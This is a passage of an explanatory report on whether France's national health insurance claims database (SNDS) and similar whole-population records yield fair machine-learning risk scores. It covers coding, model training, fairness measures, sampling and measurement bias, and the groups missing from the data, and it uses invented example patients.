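# Do national health insurance claims data make machine-learning risk scores fair?

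## What is a national claims database, and how does it become a risk score?

A claims database stores the records that doctors, pharmacies and hospitals create to get paid for the care they give. Where public health insurance covers nearly every resident, its claims database does too. France's database, the Système national des données de santé (SNDS), links reimbursement claims, hospital stays and causes of death. It holds up to 20 years of history on more than 67 million people (Bacry, 2025, *Building a data-driven healthcare system*).

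Researchers use such databases to train risk scores, which are numbers estimating how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as a hospital stay or death, within a set period. A health service can use these scores to decide whom to invite for screening or offer extra support. *Prédire la suite d'un parcours de soins* (Haugomat, Manns and colleagues, 2026) reports that France's national insurer now proposes to use its data for this kind of personalised prevention. The study, from the statistics department of the French health ministry, is the largest attempt so far to predict illness from the SNDS.

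One advantage of national claims data is that people do not have to volunteer or attend a particular hospital to be included. This should reduce sampling bias, the error that arises when the people in the data differ systematically from the people the score is meant for. It may not reduce measurement bias, which arises when people in the same state of health have different records depending on their group.

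### One patient's trail

Claire, an invented patient, is 66, smokes and has high blood pressure. In January 2019 she visits her GP, who measures her blood pressure, asks about her smoking and worries about her arteries. The insurer receives a claim for a consultation with the date, the price and a code for the doctor's specialty (01, general medicine), but no diagnosis or reason for the visit. Her blood pressure reading and her smoking are recorded only in the GP's notes.

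Claire takes her prescription to a pharmacy, which dispenses low-dose aspirin and bills for code 3474419. The code identifies the product as Kardegic 75 mg in a box of 30 sachets, and even specifies that the sachets are made of paper, aluminium and polyethylene. But the claim does not include the GP's reason for prescribing the aspirin, and the database does not show whether Claire takes it.

The next entry is for a blood test for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, recorded under the code 0592. According to Health Data Hub's *Nomenclature des actes* (2026), every reimbursable laboratory test in France has a number of up to four digits, a name and a price coefficient. (The Health Data Hub is the public body that handles requests for access to the SNDS.) Since January 2024, each unit of the coefficient has been worth €0.25 in mainland France, so a test with a coefficient of 500 costs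 €125. Reimbursement depends on the price and not the result, so the code is the same whether the patient's kidneys are healthy or failing.

In September Claire has a stroke, and her record becomes much more detailed. Haugomat and colleagues give a realistic sequence of entries for such a case. It starts with an emergency admission and an MRI scan of the head (ACQN001), followed by a diagnosis from the International Classification of Diseases, I63.4, a cerebral infarction due to an embolism. The stay also gets a pricing group (01M303) and a code for the stroke unit's intensive care beds, and rehabilitation adds scores for how much help the patient needs with daily life. The database still omits most ordinary drugs given on the ward, and Health Data Hub warns that users cannot identify the blood tests done during a stay in a public hospital.

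If Claire died, a doctor would certify the causes and a national centre would code them. Death certificates do not share a patient number with the other two sources, so the SNDS matches them on age, sex, place of residence, date of death and similar details. This works for roughly 80 to 90% of deaths, according to the European Medicines Agency's catalogue entry, *Système National des Données de Santé (French national health system main database)* (2024). The reimbursement data also include the date of death, so if the match fails, the database may still show that a patient died but not why.

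Patients with a serious or chronic disease can obtain long-term illness status, known as ALD, which gives them fuller reimbursement for that disease and puts its diagnosis code in the claims even without a hospital stay. Claire does not have this status for her high blood pressure, so her record contains no diagnosis before September.

She is not unusual. Haugomat and colleagues counted 28 billion coded events from 2018 to 2022. About 3% were diagnoses, and only half of the people in the data had even one. The Health Data Hub's *Session d'information sur les données du SNDS et leurs modalités d'accès* (2026), a course for prospective users, lists other information missing from the data: alcohol, diet, exercise, family history, body measurements and any medicine the insurer does not reimburse. The SNDS also has little social information. It shows whether someone has the top-up insurance meant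 for people on low incomes and how deprived their municipality is, but not their salary, occupation or level of education.

### Why the records look like this

None of these gaps is an accident. The system's builders wanted to follow money, and they collected what that required.

The hospital part is the oldest. Hospitals could join from 1985, and short-stay hospitals had to from 1994 (Safon, *Le repérage des maladies et du handicap dans les bases médico-administratives*, 2019). Its first purpose was to help allocate hospital budgets (Health Data Hub, *Formation sur le SNDS et ses modalités d'accès*, 2026). Software now sorts each stay into a pricing group based on its diagnoses, procedures and length, so hospitals have a financial interest in how they code.

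The French parliament ordered the reimbursement database in 1999. France sets an annual national target for health insurance spending, and Lacroix and Grosjean (2023), in *Système National des Données de Santé*, trace the database to the need to track spending against that target across all insurance schemes. A 2017 review, *Value of a national administrative database to guide public decisions*, describes the aim slightly more broadly, as measuring both the use and the cost of care. The law of 26 January 2016 created the SNDS, added causes of death to it, and made research an official purpose.

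France's national claims database now takes in about 1.2 billion claim forms, 12 million hospital stays and 500,000 death certificates a year, according to the Health Data Hub. French law prohibits anyone from using the data to exclude a person from insurance cover or change that person's premiums. A French risk score built on the data can therefore legally be used to guide prevention or care, but not to set the price of an individual's policy.

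### Claims and other routine records

South Korea and Taiwan also have national health insurance, and their claims databases, like the French one, consist of records that exist because somebody sought payment. England and Scotland fund their health services from taxation. A GP there does not bill an insurer for each visit, and the main record of the visit is the clinical note, which can include a diagnosis, a blood pressure reading and whether the patient smokes. In this report, "whole-population routine data" means either kind of record when it covers nearly all residents, and "claims" means only insurance records. The two kinds overlap a little, because the English health service also pays hospitals partly according to coded activity.

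Richer records often come with narrower coverage. Haugomat and colleagues compare the SNDS with the English data behind BEHRT, an earlier prediction model. GPs had volunteered to share those records, and BEHRT was trained on 1.6 million patients with at least five visits each. The American models in the same comparison were trained on data from particular hospital networks. Denmark's national registers, by contrast, cover about 6 million people and link hospital diagnoses to income, education, work and address, so a researcher there can check a score against income directly.

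Because of these differences, a finding from one database may not apply to another. French billing rules can cause distortions that may not exist in Scottish GP notes, and a risk score that works well on Scottish data may not work on a database with no GP diagnoses.

### From codes to a score

Training a model means showing a computer many past cases whose endings are already known. Haugomat and colleagues did it as follows.

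For each person, they drew a random date between mid-2018 and mid-2022. The model's input was the person's date of birth, sex and all codes recorded before that date, from a vocabulary of 78,118. The label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, came from what happened afterwards. Their main label was whether the person had a first hospital stay for a given group of diseases within the following year. They did this for 181 groups of diseases and added death as a further outcome.

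If Claire's random date is 1 March 2019, her input is the GP visit, the aspirin, the blood test and anything recorded earlier. Her label for strokes and related diseases is 1 because she was hospitalised for one in September. Someone who was not hospitalised for these diseases gets 0, and someone who had already been hospitalised for one before their random date is excluded from that prediction.

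A diagnosis made in hospital counted as known only from the day of discharge. Otherwise, a model could appear to predict a stroke by using records from the hospital stay in which doctors treated it.

A computer cannot do arithmetic on a box of aspirin, so the next step turns codes into numbers. The researchers gave each code a list of 300 numbers, calculated from how often it occurs within 30 days of every other code in the same person's history. Codes that tend to occur together get similar lists. They then added up each person's lists, giving less weight to older events:

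v(τ) = Σ vⱼ · exp(−(t₀ − tⱼ)/τ)

Here vⱼ is the list for event j, tⱼ is its date, t₀ is the prediction date and τ sets how quickly an event's weight falls with time. They used five values of τ, from 7 days to infinity. Aspirin that Claire collected 40 days before her prediction date has a weight of about 0.3% when τ is 7 days and about 90% when τ is a year, so the model's input reflects both her recent care and her longer history. They compressed the result and fed it to a method that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

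The researchers also trained BEHRT-SNDS, which is based on the design of a language model, on data from about 50 million people. It processes up to 512 of a person's most recent codes as if they were words in a text. The researchers first trained it to fill in codes they had hidden, and then to predict the labels.

A model can predict well for the people it was trained on and fail on new ones. The researchers therefore reserved everyone born in January, April, July or October, about a third of the total, for testing. Claire, who was born in April, was in this group. EDP-Santé, a French sample that links SNDS records to income and other social data, consists of people born in the first days of those same months, so any comparison of rich and poor in that sample uses people who were excluded from training. The researchers also tested the models on a later period to check whether they still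 worked after changes in medical practice and coding. For one-year predictions, training dates stopped in mid-2020 and the later test began in mid-2021.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose Claire's score is 8%. Whether anyone contacts her depends on the threshold, the score above which a person is flagged for action. She would get a call if the threshold were 5%, but not if it were 10%.

The choice of threshold matters a good deal. When Haugomat and colleagues predicted death within a year among people aged 35 to 65, they graded the flags on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The flags from BEHRT-SNDS got 0.28 with a threshold of 50% and 0.38 with a threshold of 15%, even though the risk scores were the same.

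The table shows an invented test on 1,000 people with a threshold of 10%.

| | Had the outcome within a year | Did not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 true positives | 90 false positives |
| Not flagged | 30 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

Of the 100 people who go on to have the outcome, the score did not flag 30, including Claire. This share, 30%, is the false negative rate. Of the 900 people who do not have the outcome, the score flagged 90. This share, 10%, is the false positive rate. If the threshold is lowered, the false negative rate falls or stays the same, and the false positive rate rises or stays the same.

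Two other measures use the risk scores from which the flags are made. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. Of the people given a 10% risk, about 10% should have the outcome. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen case (someone who has the outcome) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the share of cases flagged against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

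A model can reach a high AUC for predicting death largely from age, because old people die more often than young ones. In the French study, a model that used only age and sex reached an AUC of 0.912 for death within a year, compared with 0.961 for BEHRT-SNDS. The researchers therefore relied on a stratified AUC. They compared cases with non-cases of the same sex and similar age, then averaged the results, giving more weight to groups with more cases. The stratified AUC was roughly 0.5 for the age-and-sex model and 0.822 for BEHRT-SNDS.

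### What "fair" could mean

In *What is Fair?*, a review of machine learning for health, Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) found more than two dozen definitions of fairness. Most health research focuses on whether a model performs similarly across groups, which leaves four main definitions for a risk score.

Equal calibration means that about 10% of people given a 10% risk go on to have the predicted outcome, among rich and poor alike. Equal error rates mean that the score misses the same share of future patients in each group (the false negative rate), raises false alarms at the same rate, or both. Gao and colleagues suggest prioritizing the false negative rate when missed cases do the most harm. Equal AUC means that the score ranks people equally well within each group. Haugomat and colleagues compare AUC between French income groups.

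Equal benefit is harder to pin down. One version uses net benefit, which Haugomat and colleagues mention as a possible alternative to AUC when a programme selects people by risk. It counts true positives and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of people and p is the threshold. A threshold of 10% implies that finding one case is worth nine false alarms. In the table, the 90 false positives therefore cancel 10 of the 70 true positives, leaving a net gain of 60 cases per 1,000 people. This calculation assumes that a flag does as much good in one group as in another, which fails if some flagged people cannot get an appointment.

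Even a good score usually won't pass all these tests together. If we halved the score of everyone in the poorest tenth of the population, their ranking would not change, so the AUC within that group would stay the same. But their scores would be badly calibrated, and many fewer of them would cross the threshold. Even a score that is well calibrated in every group can miss more patients in one of them, and Gao and colleagues stress that many fairness criteria cannot hold at the same time. So we can't say whether national claims data make risk scores fair without specifying the measure and the groups.

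Any measure they choose will compare the score with the recorded label, not with anyone's actual health. If a man has a stroke at home and never reaches a hospital, his label for a hospital stay is 0, and a predicted risk of 1% will count as accurate.

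## Why might data on a whole population make a risk score fairer?

A man who has a stroke at home is almost certainly in the French database, even though nobody recruited him for a study. People who argue for national data start from this fact but draw different conclusions from it.

### Who makes the claim

French researchers who use the claims to study the effects of medicines have made the strongest statement about the data's representativeness. In 2017 they called it "near perfect" because the database covered 98.8% of the population. EPI-PHARE's *Use of the French National Health Data System (SNDS) in pharmacoepidemiology* (2024) puts coverage at 99%. Such high coverage is a great advantage in a drug study, because researchers don't have to ask whether the patients studied resemble those who take the drug. But the 2017 researchers were writing about drugs, not risk scores or fairness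 between groups.

Haugomat and colleagues describe the SNDS as unique in the world because it is very large and centralised, covers a country's whole population, and does not rely on volunteers. They think this makes it well suited to training large models. But they list socio-economic bias among the open questions, and they want researchers to study it before health services start using such models widely.

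The team behind Foresight, an English model, directly links whole-population data to fairness. Foresight predicts the next event in a person's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. According to King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), researchers there and at University College London (UCL) were training it on the records of 57 million people. These are routine data from the whole population, not insurance claims. Chris Tomlinson of UCL, who co-leads the research, said national data could represent "the kaleidoscopic diversity of England's population", including minority groups and rare diseases, which he said are "often excluded from research".

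The argument is that a model learns patterns from the people in its training data, so if the data include few people from a group, the model applies other people's patterns to that group and makes more mistakes there. Volunteer studies and single hospitals include few people from some groups. A national database includes nearly everyone, so each group appears in its true proportion, and even a small group contains many people.

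### Where Foresight stands now

Foresight would be a natural test of this argument, but NHS England paused it in June 2025, a month after it was announced. The GP records in its training data came from a collection meant for Covid-19 research. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it that the records were being used to train an AI model. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

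The pause seems to have lasted. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, last edited in July 2025, describes the project as "currently paused". The privacy campaign group medConfidential, a fierce critic of Foresight, found the same notice there more than a year later. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that a new legal direction in 2026 authorised wider use of the GP data, which could remove the original obstacle.

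The team planned to check groups separately. *Foresight*, a set of slides by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson (2025), lists an evaluation of both AUC and calibration across about 1,500 diseases, as well as subgroup analyses by age, sex and ethnicity, but not by deprivation. The slides, the announcement and the case study contain no results for any group.

According to medConfidential, a preprint followed in August 2026 that stresses ethnicity and representation of the population. medConfidential objects that the preprint's list of datasets omits the NHS's best ethnicity data, a collection that combines records from across the health service. This account is hostile and doesn't establish whether the preprint reports accuracy for each group. The objection still matters in practice, because researchers can't check a score for a minority group unless the data reliably show who belongs to it, however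 many of its members are included.

### What goes wrong with volunteers

Volunteers for a study can differ from the general population, a problem that a national database avoids. The UK Biobank study, for example, recruited about 500,000 people across the UK between 2006 and 2010. Its participants are more often white British than the general population, and on average more affluent and better educated. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, used data from 402,799 of them to train Delphi-2M, a model that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, and of death, from a person's earlier diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking.

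UK Biobank recruited volunteers aged 37 to 73, mostly between 40 and 70, and then added their earlier medical histories. The data can include someone's chickenpox at age six but no deaths before recruitment, because only living people could volunteer. Recorded mortality is therefore zero until people join and then jumps. The jump does not happen at a single age because people joined at different ages, but many deaths are still missing compared with national statistics. Deadly diseases such as cancer also look rarer than they are, because people who had already died of them could not join.

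UK Biobank recorded smoking, drinking and body mass at recruitment, which is when deaths begin to appear in the data. A model could easily learn a false link between having a recorded weight and dying. To break this link, the researchers randomly shifted the dates of these entries, by up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later. They think this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking, drinking and weight in the model.

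People enter a claims database because they are insured, so the data include the death of a 45-year-old who dies before any study could recruit her.

Delphi-2M also learned patterns created by gaps in UK Biobank's records. UK Biobank took diagnoses from GPs, hospitals, registries and questionnaires, but it did not have every source for every person and period. Suppose two participants, Ann and Bob, are equally sick, but only Ann's hospital records reached UK Biobank. Ann has hospital diagnoses before and after her prediction date, while Bob has none. A model trained on many such pairs will learn that people with past hospital diagnoses tend to get more, and it will give Bob a low score because his hospital records are missing.

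For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicted rates ten times higher, on average, in people who already had some other hospital record. For septicaemia, which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the rate was eight times higher. Some of this difference must be real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of these associations are artefacts of incomplete data.

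A national system that receives records from every hospital should avoid most of this error, but it may still have little information about some people. Wahbi El-Bouri of the University of Liverpool, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, objected that the NHS rarely collects data on healthy people, because patients come when something is already wrong. This is only partly true of a claims database. Over 20 years nearly everyone uses a service that the insurer pays for, so few healthy people are missing entirely. The harder problem is that a nearly empty record may belong to a healthy person or to a sick one who has not seen a doctor.

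### Why coverage matters more than size

A short calculation shows what nearly complete coverage achieves. Let c be the share of the population in the data. Let r_in be the average risk of the people in the data, r_out the average risk of those left out, and r the true average for everyone. Then:

r_in − r = (1 − c) × (r_in − r_out)

Suppose people in the data have a 10% risk of some outcome and those left out have a 30% risk. If the data cover half the population, the true average is 20%, and the data understate it by 10 percentage points. If they cover 99%, the true average is 10.2%, and the error is only 0.2 points. The error shrinks because fewer people are missing, even though their risk is still 30%.

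The formula does not include the number of people in the data, so a study of a million volunteers can be as wrong as a study of a thousand if the same kinds of people stay away from both and both leave out most of the population.

The formula also works within a single group, using the group's own coverage, which can be much lower than the country's. If a database covers 99% of a country but only 60% of a small minority, the error for that minority is 8 points, assuming the same risks as before.

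### A volunteer model meets a whole population

This suggests that Delphi-2M should do badly outside UK Biobank. Shmatko and colleagues tested it, without retraining or adjusting it, on Danish registers of hospital admissions and deaths, which cover the whole population and are not insurance claims. The model used diagnoses recorded up to the start of 2016 to predict diseases in 2017 for the 1.93 million people living in Denmark who were aged 50 to 80 at the start of 2016.

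The average AUC was 0.67 on the Danish data, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank participants. Diseases that were easy to predict in one country were usually easy to predict in the other. The small drop may not be due to volunteer bias, because the Danish registers have no information on smoking, drinking or body mass, so Delphi-2M's predictions were made without it.

A model trained on volunteers does not necessarily fail on the general population. On average, Delphi-2M ranked Danes by risk almost as well as it ranked the British volunteers.

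But the missing deaths in UK Biobank mainly distort the level of risk, which an AUC does not measure. The Danish figure is also an average over nearly two million people, so a poor result for a minority of 20,000 would barely change it. The test shows that volunteer bias need not ruin a model's overall ranking of people by risk, but it is much weaker evidence about which groups the model ranks poorly.

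### One hospital, or one region

Data from a single hospital have a different weakness, because they describe the people who live nearby. The first version of Foresight had this problem, since its developers trialled it in two NHS trusts, King's College Hospital and South London and Maudsley, before moving to national data.

*Benchmarking survival machine learning models for 10-year cardiovascular disease risk prediction* provides evidence that location matters. It compares models trained on a large set of electronic health records (not claims), with London's patients kept aside for testing. Some models did worse in London, particularly the random survival forest, which combines many decision trees. They were still well calibrated for predicted risks below 20%, but above that the random survival forest in particular became less reliable.

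The researchers attribute the decline to London's different ethnic mix. They also suspect that the models relied too heavily on age and so overestimated older people's risk. London differs from the rest of the country in other ways, so ethnicity may not be the whole explanation. A national training set would have included London, but that alone might not have fixed the problem. The researchers recommend recalibrating the models for minority ethnic groups, which requires enough data on each group.

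### Enough cases to learn from

Volunteer studies often do not have enough data on minority ethnic groups. *Population-specific dementia risk prediction using deep transfer learning in diverse populations* used UK Biobank, where fewer than 5% of participants are from non-white ethnic groups. Among about half a million volunteers, the researchers had 133 dementia cases in Black participants and 152 in Asian participants. They acknowledge that these small numbers made their estimates less certain and made it harder to find risk factors specific to each group.

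Suppose a score misses 30% of those 133 Black patients. With so few cases, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the actual false negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. If the rate for white patients were 25%, nobody could tell whether the score was worse for Black patients. With a hundred times as many cases, the margin would shrink to less than one point.

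Some groups have too few cases of a disease to check whether a risk score is equally accurate for them. When Shmatko and colleagues compared Delphi-2M's accuracy across groups, they had to leave out any age and sex bracket in which a group had fewer than six cases of a disease. This can rule out any test for a rare disease in a small minority.

The size of the SNDS helps here. One per cent of the people in it is about 670,000, more than the whole of UK Biobank. France has also offered researchers a random sample of one in 97 people from its claims, or about 780,000 people. The sample is representative because it doesn't rely on volunteers. But a disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear in only about eight people in the sample, compared with about 670 in the full database.

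When Haugomat and colleagues trained the model that turns codes into lists of numbers on 10 million people instead of 1 million, its average stratified AUC rose by 0.08. Increasing the training set from 10 million to 30 million added another 0.015. These averages cover the whole population, so they don't show that small groups gained as much. Some rare diseases also remained hard to predict.

Even in a national database, a group that makes up 1% of the population has roughly 1% of the influence on the model, because training usually reduces the average error over everyone. The model can improve for the country as a whole while hardly improving for that group.

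According to the website Our Narratives, Tom Fitzgerald, one of Delphi-2M's developers, has said that the model can perform better for some minority ancestry groups and for people in deprived areas than for the white majority. He explained that the model has more cases to learn from where disease is more common. This report is second-hand and gives no figures, but the number of recorded cases plausibly matters more than the number of people. A group can have few recorded cases because it is healthy or because its illnesses go undiagnosed.

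### Does Varoquaux answer the claim?

Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher and one of Haugomat's co-authors on the French study, had already argued that no data can be unbiased. In *AI for health*, Varoquaux (2025) first accepts much of the case for better sampling. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, work badly on dark skin, and doctors adapted heart procedures to men's symptoms and anatomy. He blames both problems on clinical studies that included too few of the people affected.

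He then argues that sampling the right people is not enough, because data also reflect past decisions about whom and what to measure. For example, he says, a model trained on past salaries and used to recommend pay will recommend less for a woman than for an equally qualified man.

A model trained on an entire country's payroll would have data on every working woman, but it would still recommend paying women less. If anything, it would reproduce the pay gap more precisely. Similarly, a national archive of oximeter readings could include every dark-skinned patient and still have their oxygen levels wrong. Data on a whole population therefore cannot guarantee a fair score.

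Varoquaux also argues that bias depends on what the data are for. People who have spent two days in hospital are in worse health than people who have not, so a careless comparison would make hospitals look dangerous. Including the whole country would not fix this, because the patients were sicker to begin with.

This second argument matters less for a score that only forecasts, because we can predict who will be in hospital next year without knowing whether hospitals do people good. It matters when someone uses the forecast to decide whom to help. An official planning stroke beds needs to know how many people hospitals will admit for strokes, and the SNDS records nearly all such admissions. People running a prevention programme need to know who would benefit from a phone call, and a predicted admission is only a rough guide to that. The same score could therefore be nearly unbiased for planning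 beds but badly biased for choosing whom to call.

Varoquaux shows that a score can be unfair even when everyone is in the data, though it's not clear that anyone thinks otherwise. NHS England says in a case study that to benefit all patients, "the AI must be trained on data that represents everyone". It treats representation as necessary for a fair model but doesn't claim that it is enough. Varoquaux's examples of oximeters and heart procedures support the same point.

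His argument also doesn't justify treating all data alike, since he says himself that some data suit a particular goal better than others. For a score meant for everyone living in France, insurance claims covering 99% of the population have a clear advantage over data from volunteers, at least on sampling. He limits this advantage to sampling bias but doesn't refute it. How much bias remains depends on who is in the missing 1% and on how accurately the insurance claims describe everyone else.

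## Who is missing from a database that covers nearly everyone?

People can be missing from a claims database in three ways, as these invented examples show. Karim lives in Marseille without a residence permit and has never applied for help with medical bills, so no insurer has a record of him. Lucas is 22 and has insurance, but he hasn't seen a doctor or collected a prescription for four years. The database may list him, but it holds no information about his health. Odile sees a nurse every fortnight at a public psychiatric clinic. The clinic reports these visits, but because she has never stayed in its hospital, researchers can't connect them to the rest of her record.

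A coverage figure counts people, so it can't show what is missing from Lucas's or Odile's record. Karim may not even be counted as missing in the best-known French figure.

### 98.8% of what?

Bezin, Duong and Lassalle, who called the data's representativeness "near perfect" in 2017, gave this figure for "the French population". *Health trajectories before initiation of non-invasive ventilation for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* (2023) repeats the number but applies it to "the population living in France". *Health care expenditures among long-term survivors of pediatric solid tumors* (2022) gives more than 95%.

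The 98.8% probably refers to people with French health insurance, who are a different group from the French population or people living in France. France has long had separate insurance schemes for different occupations, and these schemes started sending their data at different times. Boussac-Zarebska, Brocca and colleagues (2021), in *Choix de la population de reference dans l'estimation de taux de recours*, state that since 2009 the schemes in the claims data have covered more than 98% of people who belong to any scheme. *Secondary prevention of acute coronary syndrome with antiplatelet agents in real life* (2020) also links its 99% figure to the schemes included.

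If this is right, the missing 1.2% were people whose insurer had not sent its data. Karim has no insurer, so he is in neither the numerator nor the denominator. The figure would be 98.8% however many people in France were uninsured.

Most of the gap between schemes should have closed by now. Every scheme except those of the two houses of parliament has supplied claims since March 2016, according to the *Guide d'utilisation du système national des données de santé pour la surveillance* (2024) from Santé publique France, the national public health agency.

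Researchers sometimes leave out people whom the full database covers. The ventilation study used only the general scheme, which covers about 76% of the population, including private-sector employees, because the available data varied by year and scheme. In 2016 the other schemes mainly covered farmers and farm workers (6%), self-employed people (5%), and civil servants, students and others insured through mutual societies (11%). France has since moved students and the self-employed into the general scheme, but training a score only on that scheme's data would still leave out most farmers.

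### Insured people and residents

French health insurance is open to anyone who works in France or has lived there legally for at least three months. The census counts everyone who usually lives in the country, whatever their nationality, including people who sleep on the street. The two populations mostly overlap, but the claims data include insured people who live abroad and leave out residents who have no insurance.

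*Value of a national administrative database to guide public decisions* describes the random sample of one in 97 people from the French claims as representative of insurance beneficiaries, who are not quite the same group as residents.

People who leave France cause a less obvious problem. Insurers usually learn when a member dies, but Boussac-Zarebska and colleagues report that insurers seldom learn when one moves abroad. Those who left then look like healthy people who never need a doctor, which makes their group's risk look lower than it is. Suppose a database lists 1,000 people from some group, and 300 of them have left the country. If 5% of the 700 who stayed go into hospital in a year, the database shows 35 patients among 1,000 people, a risk of 3.5% instead of 5%.

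To find out how many residents the SNDS includes, we need a list of people that doesn't come from the insurers. EDP-Santé provides one. It starts from a panel kept by France's statistics office, which draws on birth and death records, censuses, payrolls, the electoral roll and tax files, so people can enter it without ever having seen a doctor. *L'EDP-Santé* (Dubost and Leduc, 2020) reports that when the national insurer searched the SNDS for the panel's members, it found 98.2% of the 3.4 million who had an identity number and could have used care since 2008. Among the 3.1 million who also appeared in tax files, it found 99.5%.

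This is better evidence than the 98.8%, and it shows that very few ordinary residents are missing. But the search only works for people with an identity number. In the panel, 99.5% of people born in France had one, compared with 79% of people born abroad.

The real gap for immigrants is probably much smaller than 21%. Only 7% of the foreign-born people without a number ever appeared in the tax files, and 40% appeared only in an old full census. Dubost and Leduc therefore think most had not stayed long in France. But people without papers or a fixed address are also less likely to be in tax files, so this check is least reliable for the people most likely to be missing. The same limit applies to any comparison of rich and poor based on EDP-Santé.

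### People on the edges of the system

The database includes at least some undocumented migrants. State medical aid (AME) pays for the care of people on low incomes who have lived in France for at least three months without a residence permit. Their children qualify without conditions. The general scheme processes AME claims, although the patients are not its members, and Santé publique France lists the codes that identify them.

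The national register of insured people leaves out AME recipients and asylum seekers. A study that starts from the register will therefore miss an undocumented woman with AME, even though she appears in the claims.

She also has to apply for AME. The *Premiers pas* survey of undocumented people in Paris and Bordeaux, published in 2019, found that only about half of those eligible had it. If Karim is hospitalized with appendicitis, the hospital data will include his stay, because hospitals report every stay regardless of insurance. But Health Data Hub warns that people who use only public hospitals do not enter the SNDS's own list of beneficiaries, so a researcher who starts with that list won't find him.

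Some foreign workers and students receive a provisional insurance number while officials check their papers, and a permanent one later. One person can then have two separate histories in the database, although Santé publique France describes this mainly as a problem from before a 2016 reform.

Homeless people who live in France legally have the same right to insurance as anyone else, and their claims look like anyone else's. None of the social variables that Santé publique France describes records whether someone has a home. A hospital can add a diagnosis code for homelessness, but a GP's claim has no place for it. We therefore can't use the claims alone to count the homeless people in the SNDS or to test a score on them.

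Prisoners have belonged to the general scheme since a 1994 law, and the claims data include a code for undocumented detainees. But public hospitals run the medical units inside French prisons and pay for much of the everyday care there from a general budget, without billing for each patient. A man with diabetes may therefore appear in the claims to stop treatment when he enters prison and start again when he leaves.

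Newborns usually enter the data quickly because their parents' insurance covers them, but they can be hard to tell apart. The main identifier combines the parent's insurance number with the child's sex and date of birth, so twins of the same sex share one. A birth-order number separates them in the reimbursement data, but Santé publique France considers the equivalent number in the hospital data too unreliable to use. One twin's hospital stay can therefore end up in the other's history. A child insured through both parents can instead appear as two children.

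The database also covers France's overseas departments, including Mayotte, in the Indian Ocean, since 2008. According to Santé publique France's guide, AME does not apply in Mayotte, where nearly half of residents were foreign nationals in 2017. An undocumented patient there can't enter the claims data through AME, as Karim can in Marseille. The deprivation index, which ranks municipalities from rich to poor, covers only mainland France, according to the same guide. Researchers therefore can't use it to check whether a score works equally well in rich and poor parts of Mayotte or Réunion.

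### People with insurance but no recorded care

Boussac-Zarebska and colleagues divided the number of people with at least one claim in 2017 by the number in that year's census. The overall ratio was 0.97. These are some of the results by age:

| Age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 15–24 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 25–34 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| 45–54 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 85 and over | 0.97 | 0.96 |

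Young men like Lucas are the least likely to have a claim. Some of the men without a claim may still have stayed in a public hospital, because the file used for these figures omits some public hospital stays. Most of the rest are probably healthy.

The ratios above 1 can't be right, because they would mean that more than 100% of women aged 25 to 34 had seen a doctor. Boussac-Zarebska and colleagues suspect duplicates, which are common at these ages. For example, a student who leaves her parents' insurance and gets her own can count as two people. The insurer's file of people who used care in 2022 has about 78 million lines, in a country of about 68 million people, partly because anyone who changed scheme during the year has a line for each.

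Duplicate records can hide missing people. If 6% of the women in an age group have no claims and 11% appear twice, the ratio of records to women will be 1.05, and coverage will look complete.

Dubost and Leduc found that 95% of the people in their panel had used care at least once between 2013 and 2020. Of the other 5%, some were healthy, some had died or left France, and some may have needed care but not received it. Dubost and Leduc warn that the SNDS has no information on people excluded from the health system or on undiagnosed illnesses.

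Developers of a risk score can train it only on people with at least one claim, but then the training data leave out people who stay away from doctors. Or they can add the people whom the insurer lists as having had no care. But some schemes don't supply those names, and Santé publique France advises against using the list because nobody guarantees that it is up to date. Some people on it have died or lost their insurance, and the model would treat them as perfectly healthy.

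### Care that never reaches a person's record

Even people who use a lot of care can have some of it missing from their record. A visit to an osteopath leaves no claim because French health insurance doesn't pay for it, according to Health Data Hub's public guide, *Les données dans le SNDS et de la démarche de recherche*. Charity clinics that treat people without insurance don't send claims either.

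Some claims are in the database but are not linked to the patient's identity. To protect privacy, French insurers process some abortions, some care for sexually transmitted infections and contraception for minors under fictitious insurance numbers. A 16-year-old's contraception is therefore recorded, but not in the history kept under her usual number. Privacy is a good reason for this gap, which affects girls and women more than men.

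Odile's psychiatric visits are missing because researchers can't link them to her other records. Health Data Hub explains that outpatient psychiatric care can be linked only if the same institution has also admitted the patient to hospital. Someone who has managed a serious mental illness for ten years without a hospital stay may therefore seem never to have had psychiatric care.

Nursing home residents' records are also incomplete. Many French homes use a lump sum to pay for nursing, and some also use it to pay for doctors and medicines. A frail woman's record can therefore show less care after she moves into a home, just as her health gets worse.

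Some of these gaps may close. A 2019 law extended the SNDS to school medical visits, mother-and-child clinics and occupational health checks, but the extension has mostly not been carried out yet. In June 2026 the main database still relied on its three original sources, and records from the offices that assess disability were due to be added during the year.

### South Korea, Taiwan and Japan

Other national insurance systems leave out different people. In South Korea, about 97% of people have contributory insurance, and Medical Aid, a tax-funded programme, covers most of the rest, who are the poorest. The national insurer's database includes both groups. Since July 2019, foreigners who stay for at least six months have had to enrol. But a widely used research sample of about a million people, drawn from the 2002 population, excluded non-citizens.

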